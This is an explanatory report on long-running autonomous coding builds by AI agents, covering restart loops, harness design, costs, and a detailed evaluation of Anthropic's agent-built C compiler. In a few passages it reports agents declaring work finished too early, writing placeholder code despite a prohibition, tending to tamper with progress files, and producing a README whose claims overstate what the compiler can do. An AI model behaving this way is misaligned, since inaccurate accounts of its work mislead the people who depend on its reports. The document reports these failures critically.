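# Multi-hour autonomous builds of large software projects by AI agents

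## What an autonomous build is and which ones have been run

In an autonomous build, a person sets the goal and prepares the working environment, then AI agents write a large program over hours, days or weeks without anyone directing the individual steps. Since 2025, AI companies and independent programmers have tried this on chat applications, web browsers, operating systems and a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, an account from the code-editor company Cursor, Lin described the targets as projects that typically take human teams months. Programmers want to know whether they can hand over whole projects to agents. Forecasters treat the builds as evidence about how soon AI could do engineering and research without people.

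### The parts of a build

An autonomous build relies on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model processes text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. On its own, a model can only reply with text. It becomes an agent when another program runs it in a loop with tools, usually a shell (which accepts typed commands) and a file editor. The model requests a command, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next command. An agent can therefore write a file, try to run it, read the error message and correct the file.

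The harness is everything around the model: the loop, the prompt with its standing instructions, the tools and permissions, the isolated machine the agent works on, and any files that several agents share. Harnesses range from short scripts to large infrastructure. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a script of a few lines that kept agents from the AI company Anthropic working by starting a new session whenever the last one ended. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with 1,000 agents that claimed tasks and exchanged notes through a shared database. Each agent had its own virtual machine without internet access.

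A session is one continuous conversation with an agent. The model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, limits the session's length, and instructions, code and command output all use it up. A million-line program is roughly ten million tokens, many times the context window of the models Cursor used to build its browser, so an agent on such a project sees only part of it at any moment. A new session starts with an empty conversation, so the agent depends on whatever earlier sessions left in files. Carlini told his agents to keep extensive notes on the state of the work for this reason.

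Model providers charge by the token, and they charge more for output, which the model writes, than for input, which it reads. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its late-2026 models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Agents read far more than they write, because the conversation so far goes back into the model at each step. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, make a small game in 52 minutes. The agent wrote 148,000 tokens and read about 700,000 new ones, plus 32.5 million "cached" tokens, which the provider had already processed and bills at a discount. At full prices the session would have cost $23.28. Input also far exceeds output in large builds. Carlini's compiler took 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens. At the Fable 5.2 prices, the input would cost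 $16,000 and the output $5,600, before any discount.

The remaining terms come from ordinary software engineering. A repository stores a project's files and their history, and a commit is one saved set of changes to it. Agents that work in parallel each edit a copy and then merge their commits into the shared version. A test suite runs the program on known inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Continuous integration is a service that runs these tests automatically on new commits and can block a commit that fails. Agents left alone for a week rely mostly on tests to catch mistakes, whereas human teams also have colleagues who notice when something looks wrong. Late in the compiler project, Carlini's agents began to break old features whenever they added new ones, so he built a continuous integration pipeline with stricter enforcement.

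### No typing and no intervening

In this report, a build is autonomous if the product is large, the work takes hours or days, and no person directs individual steps. None of these criteria has a sharp threshold, but each excludes some projects. Willison's game is too small and took under an hour. A browser from January 2026 is excluded because a person steered the agent throughout, although the agent did the coding. Conffab's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* recounts how a programmer who goes by the name embedding-shapes worked with a single Codex agent for three days to produce 20,000 lines of Rust code that display web pages.

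That case shows why "no human typed code" and "no human intervened" are separate claims, and why the first is much easier to meet. Codex reviewed screenshots of Willison's game but missed a bug that put huge black spheres on the raccoons. Willison asked the agent why the spheres were there and then told it to fix them. He did not write the fix, but the bug would have remained if he had not intervened.

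The second claim needs qualifying, because people can shape a build without messaging the agents while it runs. Carlini let each agent decide what to work on next, but he put most of his effort into the tests and the environment, watched for mistakes the agents were making, and designed new tests in response. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) makes this qualification in its title.

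The 1,000-agent experiment is a purer case, though its product was a mathematical proof. The agents wrote a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and no researcher steered them during the run. But people had laid out much of the path beforehand. According to Martin, the agents started with 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way), the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas, or auxiliary results, that an earlier team had already proved. The harness also assigned one agent to lead and 999 to help, and sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each with encouragement to keep going. "Autonomous" therefore describes how a run is conducted, and the amount of help that went into preparing it has to be checked separately for each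 run.

### From seven hours to several weeks

According to Fortune (2026), models lost track of a task within seconds when ChatGPT was new, but later ones lasted for minutes and then hours. Two reports from 2025 presented run length as a selling point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran for seven hours in May. According to Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone*, its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran for 30 hours in September and wrote a chat application of about 11,000 lines, similar to Slack or Microsoft Teams, stopping when the task was complete.

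The evidence for the 30 hours came from Anthropic and its customers. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reported that the company described the run as having "minimal oversight", which allows for some oversight. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* includes a customer endorsement that mentions "30+ hours of autonomous coding". The 11,000-line program was also small compared with those produced by later builds.

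In January 2026 Cursor announced a web browser that its agents had worked on for close to a week. Lin also describes a conversion of Cursor's own code from one interface framework to another, which took over three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The new code had passed the company's automatic checks but still needed careful human review. Anthropic's C compiler followed in February after two weeks of work. In November *Cette IA a créé un tout nouveau système d’exploitation en 8 jours* (Rakt, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had produced a new operating system in eight days. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* also described the system as built from scratch.

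The reported durations, from seven hours to three weeks, do not measure the same thing, so they do not form a single trend. The 2025 figures describe single runs, whereas the compiler's two weeks are calendar time for a team of 16 agents that worked in many separate sessions. Carlini counted nearly 2,000 sessions, so even if all 16 agents had worked around the clock, the average session would have lasted under three hours. A two-week build therefore does not require a model that can stay on task for two weeks, as long as the harness lets each new session pick up the work. Lin also found periodic fresh starts necessary, because agents drifted from the task in long runs.

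Better models still account for a good part of the change. Carlini had tried the same compiler project with the whole Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any real large project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux.

A longer build is not always better. In September 2026, dozens of agents and a researcher took 11 days to produce Anthropic's first machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The later run with 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours, using a newer model and some of the earlier results.

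### The main demonstrations

The table lists the best-known builds, with the human-steered browser for comparison. The descriptions of the two browsers are based on Willison's hands-on trials. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reproduces one of those trials. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Build | Date | Model or agent | Number of agents | Duration | Lines of code | Cost | What the product could do | Source |
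|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application (Anthropic) | September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | — | 30 hours | about 11,000 | — | Workplace chat in the style of Slack or Teams | Slashdot |
| FastRender browser (Cursor) | January 2026 | Several models, with GPT-5.2 preferred for long work | hundreds at once | close to a week | over 1 million | Not published in dollars; trillions of tokens across Cursor's agents | Showed Google's home page mostly correctly, with faulty buttons | Lin; Conffab |
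| One-agent browser (embedding-shapes) | January 2026 | Codex | 1, with a person driving | 3 days | 20,000 | — | Showed Willison's weblog with the layout right and one image missing | Conffab |
| C compiler (Anthropic) | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 weeks | 100,000 | just under $20,000 | Compiled the Linux kernel for three processor families, with outside help for one start-up stage on x86 | Carlini |
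| Operating system (Anthropic) | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | — | 8 days | — | — | — | Rakt |

### What the table cannot answer

The largest gap concerns who directed the work. Two builds listed with the same number of agents can differ greatly in how much design, testing and prompt-writing people did. Carlini decided some of the compiler's architecture in advance and gave certain agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design. Lin found that the wording of the prompts mattered more than the harness or the model, and that getting the wording right took extensive experimentation, which is not counted in the week that the browser agents ran.

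Some of the direction that agents follow was written before the projects began. Before Cursor's announcement, Willison had predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. He called conformance suites "the cheat code". These are sets of tests, usually written by people before the build, that check whether a program follows a published standard. They give an agent team a very detailed description of what to build, which a team inventing a new product doesn't have.

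A line count does not measure the quality of the code. Carlini judged the compiler's code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert Rust programmer might produce. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. The compiler has been shown to work on hard inputs, but neither opinion establishes whether people or agents could keep extending it for years, as most commercial software requires.

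Line counts are the weakest of the reported numbers, because a large count may reflect either a large product or repetition that a better programmer would have avoided. Conffab puts Cursor's browser at about 1.6 million lines, eighty times the length of the browser that one person and one agent made in three days. The two programs are not equally capable, but nobody comparing the pages they display would guess an eightyfold difference. The Fermat proofs are a cleaner comparison because both establish the same theorem. The September version ran to 13 million lines, and the November version was one-seventh as long.

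Reported agent counts vary by source. Lin wrote that hundreds of agents worked on the browser at once, whereas the full title of Willison's (2026) interview with Lin, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, includes the phrase "thousands of parallel agents".

The reported length of a build depends on when timing starts and stops, and so on which version of the software counts as finished. In *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, Suiche describes a project in which Claude Fable 5 started from an empty directory and built a kernel (the core of an operating system) that could start up, based on the design of Windows NT, in 38 minutes of active work. Over the next eight days, mostly with a different model, the project grew until it could load real Windows drivers and run real Windows programs.

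Published costs usually cover model usage but not human labor. The $20,000 reported for the compiler excludes the time Carlini spent on tests and tooling, though he considered it a fraction of what the work would have cost him to do alone. Published figures can also omit failed attempts. Before Anthropic gave every agent its own machine, it tried teams of about 100 agents on a single shared machine, and had to stop or restart more than half of those runs when memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The 28.7 hours reported for the Fermat run do not include those attempts.

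## The restart loop that keeps one agent working

An agent left alone stops long before it has finished a large project. The simplest remedy is a script that restarts the agent on the same instructions whenever it stops, like the one used to build Anthropic's C compiler. Programmers call this a restart loop or, after its best-known version, a Ralph loop.

### Why an agent stops

Coding agents work in turns. The user sends a prompt, and the agent works until it judges that it has finished or needs more information, according to Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*. This works when the user is at the keyboard, but in an overnight build the agent may finish one part and wait for the next request, or ask a question that nobody is there to answer. Giving the agent more permissions doesn't solve this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an automatic mode that lets the agent run commands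 without asking first, but that mode never starts a new turn, according to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*.

An agent can also stop because it wrongly concludes that the project is complete. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes this failure in Claude when it got only a brief request, such as one for a copy of the company's chat site. Later in a project, Claude would start a new session, see that some features already worked, and declare the job done. It also tended to attempt the whole application at once, and often filled its context window halfway through a feature. The next session then began with half-written, undocumented code, and Claude spent much of that session working out what had happened.

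Some models stopped early because their context window was filling up. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to wrap up its work as it neared its own estimate of the limit. Developers call this behavior "context anxiety".

### One cycle

Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives the loop as a single line of shell code. Written out in words, it does this:

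```
repeat forever:
    start a new session with an empty conversation
    send it the text of PROMPT.md
    wait until the session ends
```

The script doesn't check whether the work is going well. Everything else happens inside the session, which uses the same prompt every cycle unless a person edits it.

With the prompt Huntley used for his own project, the agent starts each session by reading the specifications, a folder of documents that describe what the program should do. It then reads `fix_plan.md`, a list of unfinished work in order of priority, and picks the most important item. Before changing anything, it searches the code for existing work on that item. It writes the missing code and runs the tests for the part it changed. Once they pass, it updates the plan and commits it together with the code. The session ends, and the script starts a new one, in which the agent reads the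 updated plan.

Only the files and the version history carry over from one cycle to the next. Besides the specifications and the plan, Huntley's agent kept a file called `AGENT.md` with instructions for compiling and running the project. If it needed several attempts to find the right command, it was supposed to record that command there. Huntley also had the agent write down why each test mattered, because a later session that finds a failing test has to decide whether to fix the code, change the test or delete it, without any memory of why the test was written.

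Huntley insisted on one task per cycle because he had only about 170,000 tokens of context and found that results got worse as the agent used more of it. Rereading the specifications each cycle used some of that context, which he admits is wasteful. To save the rest, the main agent passed large jobs, such as searching the code, to subagents that reported back. His prompt allowed up to 500 subagents at once, but only one could build and test the program, because hundreds of simultaneous builds would have produced poor feedback. He also loosened the one-task rule as a project matured, and in his published prompt he asks for the ten most important items.

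### Ralph Wiggum and CURSED

Conffab's *Origin Story* (2026) dates the technique to about May 2025 and describes Huntley as a longtime open-source developer. He named the technique after Ralph Wiggum, a dim but cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*. In his analogy, Ralph keeps falling off a playground slide, so someone puts up a sign telling him not to jump. Each sign stands for an instruction in the prompt, which Huntley added when he saw a recurring mistake in the agent's output.

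Huntley's showpiece was CURSED, a programming language he released in September 2025. He says in *i ran Claude in a loop for three months* that he had never written a compiler before. He asked for a language like Google's Go with the keywords replaced by Gen Z slang, so that `slay` defines a function and `damn` returns a value from it. After three months, CURSED had an interpreter, which runs programs directly, and a compiler that could produce executable files for macOS, Linux and Windows. The extensions for code editors were half done, the standard library (the ready-made functions that come with a language) was incomplete, and the compiler had not yet been rewritten in CURSED itself, one of the project's main goals.

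One of the worst mistakes was in the specification for the lexer, the part of a compiler that splits source text into words and symbols. It defined one keyword for two conflicting purposes. Huntley didn't notice this for a month, and the agent wasted a lot of time on it. At another point, the compiler produced so many errors that the list filled Claude's context window. Huntley gave the list to Gemini, Google's model, and had it write a plan for the loop to follow.

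The agent also tended to write placeholders, code that compiles but doesn't do the job. Huntley prohibited them in capital letters, and when the agent ignored this, he ran extra cycles to find the placeholders and add them to the work list. Some mornings he found that the program no longer compiled and the agent could not repair it. He then had to either reset the repository to an earlier state or write new prompts to rescue the work.

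Huntley wanted to prove with CURSED that AI can build a language absent from its training data and write programs in it. This is a fairly mild test, since the model had presumably seen plenty of Go and many compilers. The loop also had guidance during its three months, and Huntley thinks the project would have been impossible without an experienced engineer in charge, though he had no experience with compilers himself. He recommends the technique only for new projects, where he expects it to get about 90% of the way, and says he would never use it on an existing code base.

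### What each design loses between cycles

When a new session starts, the agent loses everything it did not write down in the previous one. If it tried three approaches to a bug and recorded only the one that worked, it may try the other two again in a later session. But each session also starts with a nearly empty context window, and a misunderstanding from one session does not carry over to the next unless it has reached the files.

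Anthropic's 2025 harness also uses fresh sessions, but the first one has a different job. It writes a progress log, a list of features and a script to start the application, and makes the first commit. For the copy of the chat site, the feature list had more than 200 entries. Each described something a user could do, with steps for checking it, and was initially marked as failing. Anthropic instructed later sessions to work on one feature at a time, test it and then mark it as passing.

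Each of those sessions starts with the same routine. The agent reads the log and recent commits, chooses a feature, starts the application and checks that the basics still work, for instance by sending a chat message and waiting for a reply. If something is broken, the agent fixes it first, because adding new code would probably make the problem worse. *autonomous coding*, a software package with the same design, comes with a warning that each session can take 5 to 15 minutes and that building all 200 features typically takes many hours.

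The feature list makes it harder for Claude to declare the project finished too early, but later sessions depend heavily on the list the first session wrote, and a feature missing from it may never get built. The checks can also miss bugs. Claude tested the site through a browser-control tool that could not show it the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that used those alerts tended to have more bugs.

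The main alternative is one long session with automatic summaries, which developers call compaction. When the context window fills, the harness replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version. OpenAI's *Prompting* says that compaction in Codex summarises the relevant information and discards less relevant details. Dataconomy's *OpenAI says its new coding model can work for 24 hours straight* (2025) reported that OpenAI credited this process for the long runs of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max model. The agent can continue its task from the summary, but it loses whatever the summary leaves out and may not find out until it needs the missing detail.

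Long sessions therefore tend to use files as well. *The ExecPlan Pattern* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a 25-hour session in which OpenAI engineers had Codex build a design tool from an empty repository. The agent kept returning to four files: the specification, a plan with milestones, instructions for carrying out the plan, and a progress log. These resemble the files in Huntley's loop, although the conversation never restarted.

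Which design works better depends partly on the model. With Sonnet 4.5, the agent still hurried to finish even when its earlier work was summarized, so Anthropic cleared the window and started new sessions. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped hurrying, and the builds described in the March 2026 account went back to one continuous session each. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this as a case of a harness built around a weakness that a newer model no longer had. But those builds also added one agent to write a detailed specification and another to check the work, so the better model was not the only change. A cleaner test would compare fresh sessions with resumed ones on the same model and task.

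Cost does not settle the choice between fresh sessions and one long conversation either. Anthropic found that fresh starts use extra tokens and time, since each new session has to read about the earlier work before continuing. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* warns that a long conversation may cost more than a short new one because it includes more history. Both can be true because the cheaper design is the one with less to reread, which depends on the size of the files and the length of the conversation.

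In spring 2026 the loop became a built-in feature of the main coding tools. OpenAI added a `/goal` command to Codex in April. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes it as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. The user states an objective, and Codex keeps working until it judges the objective complete or uses up its token budget. OpenAI first released the command as an experiment and later turned it on by default (Vaughan, 2026, *Goal Mode*). Claude Code got a command of the same name on May 11, according to Inventive HQ.

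Unlike Huntley's script, these commands continue the same conversation, so they lose any information that compaction drops. Anthropic says that if a user closes a Claude Code session and resumes it later, the goal is kept but the counts of turns, time and tokens reset.

### How the loop goes wrong

A restart loop can build the same thing twice. Each session has to find out what already exists, usually by searching the code for particular words. If the search misses the relevant file, the agent treats the feature as missing and writes it again. Huntley added an instruction not to assume that anything is missing and to search with several subagents before making changes. He describes the problem as easy to fix, but he calls the unpredictability of these searches the technique's Achilles' heel and tells readers to adjust the instruction if they wake up to duplicates.

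The plan can also stop matching the code. Sessions add items, leave finished ones on the list and record wrong conclusions, which later sessions then act on. Huntley watched his plan closely and often threw it away. He then ran the loop with a planning prompt that had subagents compare the code with the specifications and write a new list. Anthropic instead froze the list, so that later sessions could change only the field that records whether a feature passes. The list was in JSON, a structured data format, because Claude was less likely to tamper with JSON than with ordinary text. Freezing the list keeps it from drifting but also prevents the agent from updating it with what it learns. Neither method would have caught the doubled keyword in CURSED, because that error was in the specifications used to write the plan.

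A loop keeps changing the product even after it is good enough. In the March 2026 account, one agent designed web pages while another criticised them, for 5 to 15 rounds. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, while the code tended to grow more complicated. The engineer who ran the agents regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the final one. The usual fix is to set a target and limit the number of attempts. Anthropic's example is to raise a web page's score on an automatic quality test to 90, but stop after five tries. However, a limit can end a run before a better idea appears. For a museum's website, the design agent spent nine rounds on a polished but conventional page, then scrapped it in the tenth for a three-dimensional gallery that the engineer considered a creative leap.

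Huntley's script has no stopping rule. When the list ran out or the agent went badly off course, he decided what to do next. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* advises users to name one objective and one stopping condition, and to specify which commands will prove progress. Claude Code uses a second, smaller model to read the conversation after each turn and judge whether the agent has met the condition, has not met it yet or never can. If the agent has not met it yet, the model's reason becomes guidance for the next turn. Claude Code also stops the loop when the agent goes several turns without using any tools.

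The smaller model cannot run commands or open files, so it can evaluate only what has appeared in the conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate, such as passing tests. If the condition is only that the application should work well, the smaller model must rely mostly on the agent's account.

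## Anthropic's C compiler and its sixteen agents

A restart loop works best when an agent can run a command to check whether the last change was correct. The method suits compilers well because an agent can compile a test program, run it and compare the output with the correct answer. Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, used such loops to build his C compiler, with 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents working in parallel for two weeks.

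The Linux kernel is a hard test for a compiler, the program that turns source code into processor instructions. The kernel contains millions of lines of C and relies on peculiarities of GCC, the usual compiler on Linux. If the compiler translates a single file incorrectly, the kernel may not start.

Experienced people have underestimated the job. Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools for finding compiler bugs, quotes George Necula as an example. Necula expected to spend two weeks writing a program to read C and was still fixing it a year later. He warned that the Linux code in particular ignored the language standard. An engineer commenting on Hacker News had spent nearly a decade at Google getting Clang, another major compiler, to build Linux.

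### How the agents shared the work

Carlini set up one central repository with git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. Each agent had a container, a sealed-off environment that behaves much like a separate computer, and worked there on its own copy of the code. One cycle went like this:

1. The agent chose a task and claimed it by adding a small text file to a folder called `current_tasks`. An agent that wanted to work on if-statements might add `parse_if_statement.txt`.
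2. It did the work in its own copy.
3. It fetched the changes that other agents had made in the meantime, merged them with its own and sent the result to the central repository.
4. It deleted its text file, and the loop started a new session in a fresh container.

The text files act as locks. Git rejects changes from an out-of-date copy, so if two agents claim if-statements at once, only the first claim succeeds. The second agent has to fetch the latest version, where it finds the first agent's file and picks another task. A lock covers a task rather than a piece of code, so agents with different tasks could still edit the same lines. They often did, and had to resolve the conflicts themselves when they merged.

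No agent was in charge, and the agents had no other way to communicate. Each one usually took on whatever seemed the next obvious problem. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a file of failed approaches so later sessions could avoid them. One agent accidentally shut down every running shell on its machine, including the one that ran its own loop.

Carlini gave some agents a specialty. One merged duplicate code. Another tried to make the compiler faster, and a third worked on speeding up the programs it compiled. A fourth critiqued the design of the compiler, which is written in Rust, as a Rust programmer would, and reorganized the code accordingly. A fifth maintained the documentation.

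The specialist agents had mixed success. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a developer of industrial compilers, describes the code as surprisingly well organized. The 32 source directories each had a guide, averaging 560 lines, for a total of nearly 18,000 lines of documentation for 106,000 lines of code. However, the programs the compiler produced remained slow.

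### Sixteen agents on one bug

At first the work divided easily because the test suites had hundreds of independent tests, and each agent could take a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile, such as the database SQLite or the programming language Lua.

The agents could not divide the kernel this way. Each one built the whole kernel to see whether it worked and ran into the same serious bug. They all fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so having 16 agents did not help.

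Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, which already compiles Linux correctly, as a reference. He wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.

Suppose the kernel had only 12 files. An agent compiles four of them (A, B, C and D) with the new compiler and the other eight with GCC. If the kernel works, the new compiler has handled those four correctly, and the agent can pick another four. If the kernel crashes, the problem is in A, B, C or D, because the files compiled with GCC are reliable. The agent then rebuilds the kernel with C and D compiled by GCC. If the kernel now works, A and B are probably fine, so the agent next uses the new compiler for C alone. If the kernel crashes, something in C triggers a bug. If each rebuild halves the number of files that could be at fault, eight rebuilds are enough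 to find one bad file among 256.

Each agent started with different random files, so the agents tended to find different bugs. Sixteen agents could therefore work on the kernel at once without repeating one another's work.

Halving the list can fail when two files work separately but crash together. This could happen if, for example, the new compiler's version of each file needs extra memory and the kernel has room for only one of them. Suppose B and C are such a pair. The kernel works when the new compiler builds only A and B, or only C and D, but crashes when it builds all four. For these cases Carlini needed delta debugging, which shrinks a failing example until every remaining part is needed to cause the failure. The agent starts with all four files and switches them back to GCC one at a time. The kernel still crashes after A is switched back, so A stays with GCC, and the same goes for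 D. Switching back either B or C stops the crash, so the agent identifies those two as the pair.

The agents did not find this workaround themselves. InfoQ quotes a commenter who made the same point about the whole project, saying that an engineer had to keep redesigning tests and devise a workaround when all 16 agents got stuck.

### What Carlini supplied

Before the run, Carlini specified an optimizing compiler, written from scratch without other software, that accepted the same commands as GCC, supported several kinds of processor and could compile Linux. He also required an internal representation called SSA, in which the program assigns each variable only once, making it easier to find calculations that the compiler can simplify or drop. He left the details to the agents. Shape of Code guessed that people had specified the connections between the compiler's stages in much more detail,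 but could not check because Anthropic had not published the prompts.

He spent more of his time on the tests, looking for good compiler test suites and writing scripts to build open-source programs and check the results. He thought the checks had to be nearly perfect, because the agents would work on whatever problem the tests defined, even if it wasn't the intended one.

He also changed how the tests reported their results. Thousands of lines of output use up an agent's context window, so the test program printed a few lines at most and saved the details in a log. It put each error on one line with the word ERROR and the cause, so that a simple text search would find it. It also calculated summary figures in advance so the agents didn't have to.

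Another problem was that Claude cannot tell how much time has passed and would run tests for hours. Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent had a different sample but kept it from one run to the next, so if a test passed before a change and failed after it, the change was to blame. If 16 agents each draw 10% at random, together they cover about 81% of the tests. With 1% samples they cover only about 15%, so a regression could go unnoticed for some time unless someone ran the full suite.

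Carlini added a stricter continuous integration pipeline late in the project, but it only partly helped. When he tried hard to remove several of the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and fixes still frequently broke something that had worked.

### What two weeks and $20,000 produced

The 2 billion input and 140 million output tokens cost just under $20,000. The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, averaging about a million tokens read, 70,000 written and $10 spent in each. At roughly ten tokens per line, the finished 100,000-line compiler is about a million tokens long, so the agents wrote about 140 tokens for each one in the final code. The rest presumably went into reasoning, commands, notes and code that later sessions replaced.

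The compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for x86 processors, which most PCs use, and for the ARM and RISC-V families. It also compiled the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests", a collection of difficult C programs. Carlini had not expected this to be possible so early in 2026.

On x86, the compiler still needed GCC for one part of Linux. An x86 processor starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux has a small piece of code that must run in that mode. The code has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but the new compiler's version took up more than 60. The agents never managed to shrink it enough, so the compiler passes it to GCC. The compiler doesn't need GCC for Linux on ARM or RISC-V.

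The agents' assembler and linker were also unfinished. A compiler in the narrow sense produces assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions. An assembler turns that into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces into one program. The agents had started on these two tools late in the project. Both still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's versions for his demonstration video.

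The README in *CCC*, Anthropic's public repository for the project, makes larger claims, describing the built-in assembler and linker as the default for every supported processor, with no need for outside tools. It also presents the compiler as a drop-in replacement for GCC, although Carlini wrote that it was not one yet. It reports that PostgreSQL passes all 237 of its regression tests when compiled with it, and that more than 150 other projects have built successfully.

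Claude wrote all of the README except one paragraph. In that paragraph, a person warns that the documentation may contain false claims and that nobody has validated the code for correctness, and advises readers not to use the compiler. The README's figures are therefore weaker evidence than Carlini's account or outsiders' trials.

### What happened when other people tried it

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler could not compile "hello world", the traditional first program that prints a greeting. The example came from the project's README. According to *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an account of an early trial, the report drew more than 200 comments, many of them jokes.

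Almost every C program uses header files, which describe functions and data types available to it, and some of these come with the compiler rather than with the operating system. The new compiler looked for GCC's copies in a fixed list of folders. In *Fix #1*, figitaki (2026) traced the error to that list, which covered only GCC versions 10 to 14, while recent Linux distributions had version 15. The program compiled normally on systems with an older GCC, which presumably included the agents' containers, so their tests would not have revealed the problem. The bug is weak evidence about the agents' grasp of C, but it shows how much a build can depend on the machine where the tests run.

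*CCC vs GCC* also tested the compiler on the kernel. The compiler got through all 2,844 C files without an error, but linking then failed with 40,784 errors because the compiled files contained faulty references to one another. The tester had used GCC for the 16-bit code and for files already in assembly language, but the new compiler's own assembler for everything else. Carlini's demonstration relied on GCC's assembler, so the failure need not contradict his result, but it does undermine the README's claim that the compiler needs no outside tools.

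#### Slow programs

Carlini found that the compiler's output, even with every optimization on, was less efficient than GCC's with every optimization off. Outsiders traced much of this to poor use of registers, the few very fast storage slots inside a processor. A good compiler keeps values in registers while the program needs them. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) examines code in which the new compiler instead kept moving values out to memory and loading them back for the next operation.

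*CCC vs GCC* reports that SQLite finished a set of 42 database operations in 10.3 seconds when compiled by GCC with optimization turned off. When compiled by the new compiler, it gave the same answers but took two hours and six minutes, or 737 times as long. A single query took up 98% of that time. Inserting 100,000 rows took only 1.7 times as long as with GCC.

The tester's explanation accounts for a slowdown of about 12 times at most, but the slow query ran 158,000 times slower. The tester said that the query repeats a step about a billion times, and that each step runs roughly four times slower, with a further penalty of two or three times because the program is so large. Repeating the step more often doesn't change that ratio. The GCC version answered the query in 0.047 seconds, far too quickly for a billion steps, so it must have found the answer in a shorter way. Perhaps the new compiler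 mistranslated the part of SQLite that chooses how to run a query. The 737-fold figure would then reflect a hidden bug more than generally slow code.

Tests on other programs found smaller gaps. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is a mock political tract, but it reports real measurements of eight programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard set for comparing processors. Performance was on average more than 70% lower than with GCC. The smallest loss was less than 35%, and one program crashed every time on an ARM processor. In Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, a program that simulates a simple computer ran 2.76 times slower than with optimized GCC but 12% faster than with unoptimized GCC, so Carlini's comparison does not hold for every program.

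#### Errors the compiler missed

A compiler should also reject faulty programs. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* tested both compilers on six programs with deliberate mistakes. GCC flagged all six. The new compiler caught a missing semicolon and an undeclared variable but silently accepted the other four, including one that stored text in an integer variable. It did well on correct programs in the same trial, and its results for decimal arithmetic matched GCC's to the last digit.

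Shape of Code found the same weakness and suggested that it came from the training data, since published source code rarely contains errors of this kind. The project's tests may be a simpler explanation. According to Anthropic's README, the full compilation tests each compile a program, run it and compare its output with the expected output. Such tests cannot check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs.

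Such tests can also miss an optimization that does nothing. Shape of Code found code in the compiler for avoiding repeated calculations, but the machine code the compiler produced for a few examples still repeated them. The programs gave the right answers anyway, so comparing outputs would not have revealed the fault.

#### Wrong answers from correct programs

The most serious kind of compiler bug is a miscompilation, in which a correct program compiles without errors but then does the wrong thing. Regehr's group makes two tools, Csmith and YARPGen, that generate random programs to find such bugs. An early report on the project's GitHub page listed 14 miscompilations among 101 programs from Csmith and 5 among 101 from YARPGen.

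Regehr ran YARPGen himself and reduced each failure to a few lines of code. He gave these to Codex, which fixed the bugs without further guidance. One bug involved converting a number to a smaller type. Converting 256 to a single byte should give 0, but in one simplification step the compiler treated such conversions as if they left the number unchanged, so the compiled program could take the wrong branch.

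After 11 fixes, tests with about 200,000 random programs from YARPGen and about 200,000 from Csmith found no more miscompilations. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the compiler was so specialized for its original tests that no one could make it work more generally. Lattner had raised a similar worry in his review. The random tests are good evidence against the strong version of that worry, although they cover only part of C and do not check whether the compiler rejects faulty programs.

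Regehr was still not impressed by the bugs. He thought they were the sort of mistake people make when they write a C compiler without reading the standard carefully, and he could not recall finding one like them in GCC. He believed that many programmers could not write a compiler this capable in six months, but that people who work on production compilers would not find this one useful even as a prototype.

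### After the release

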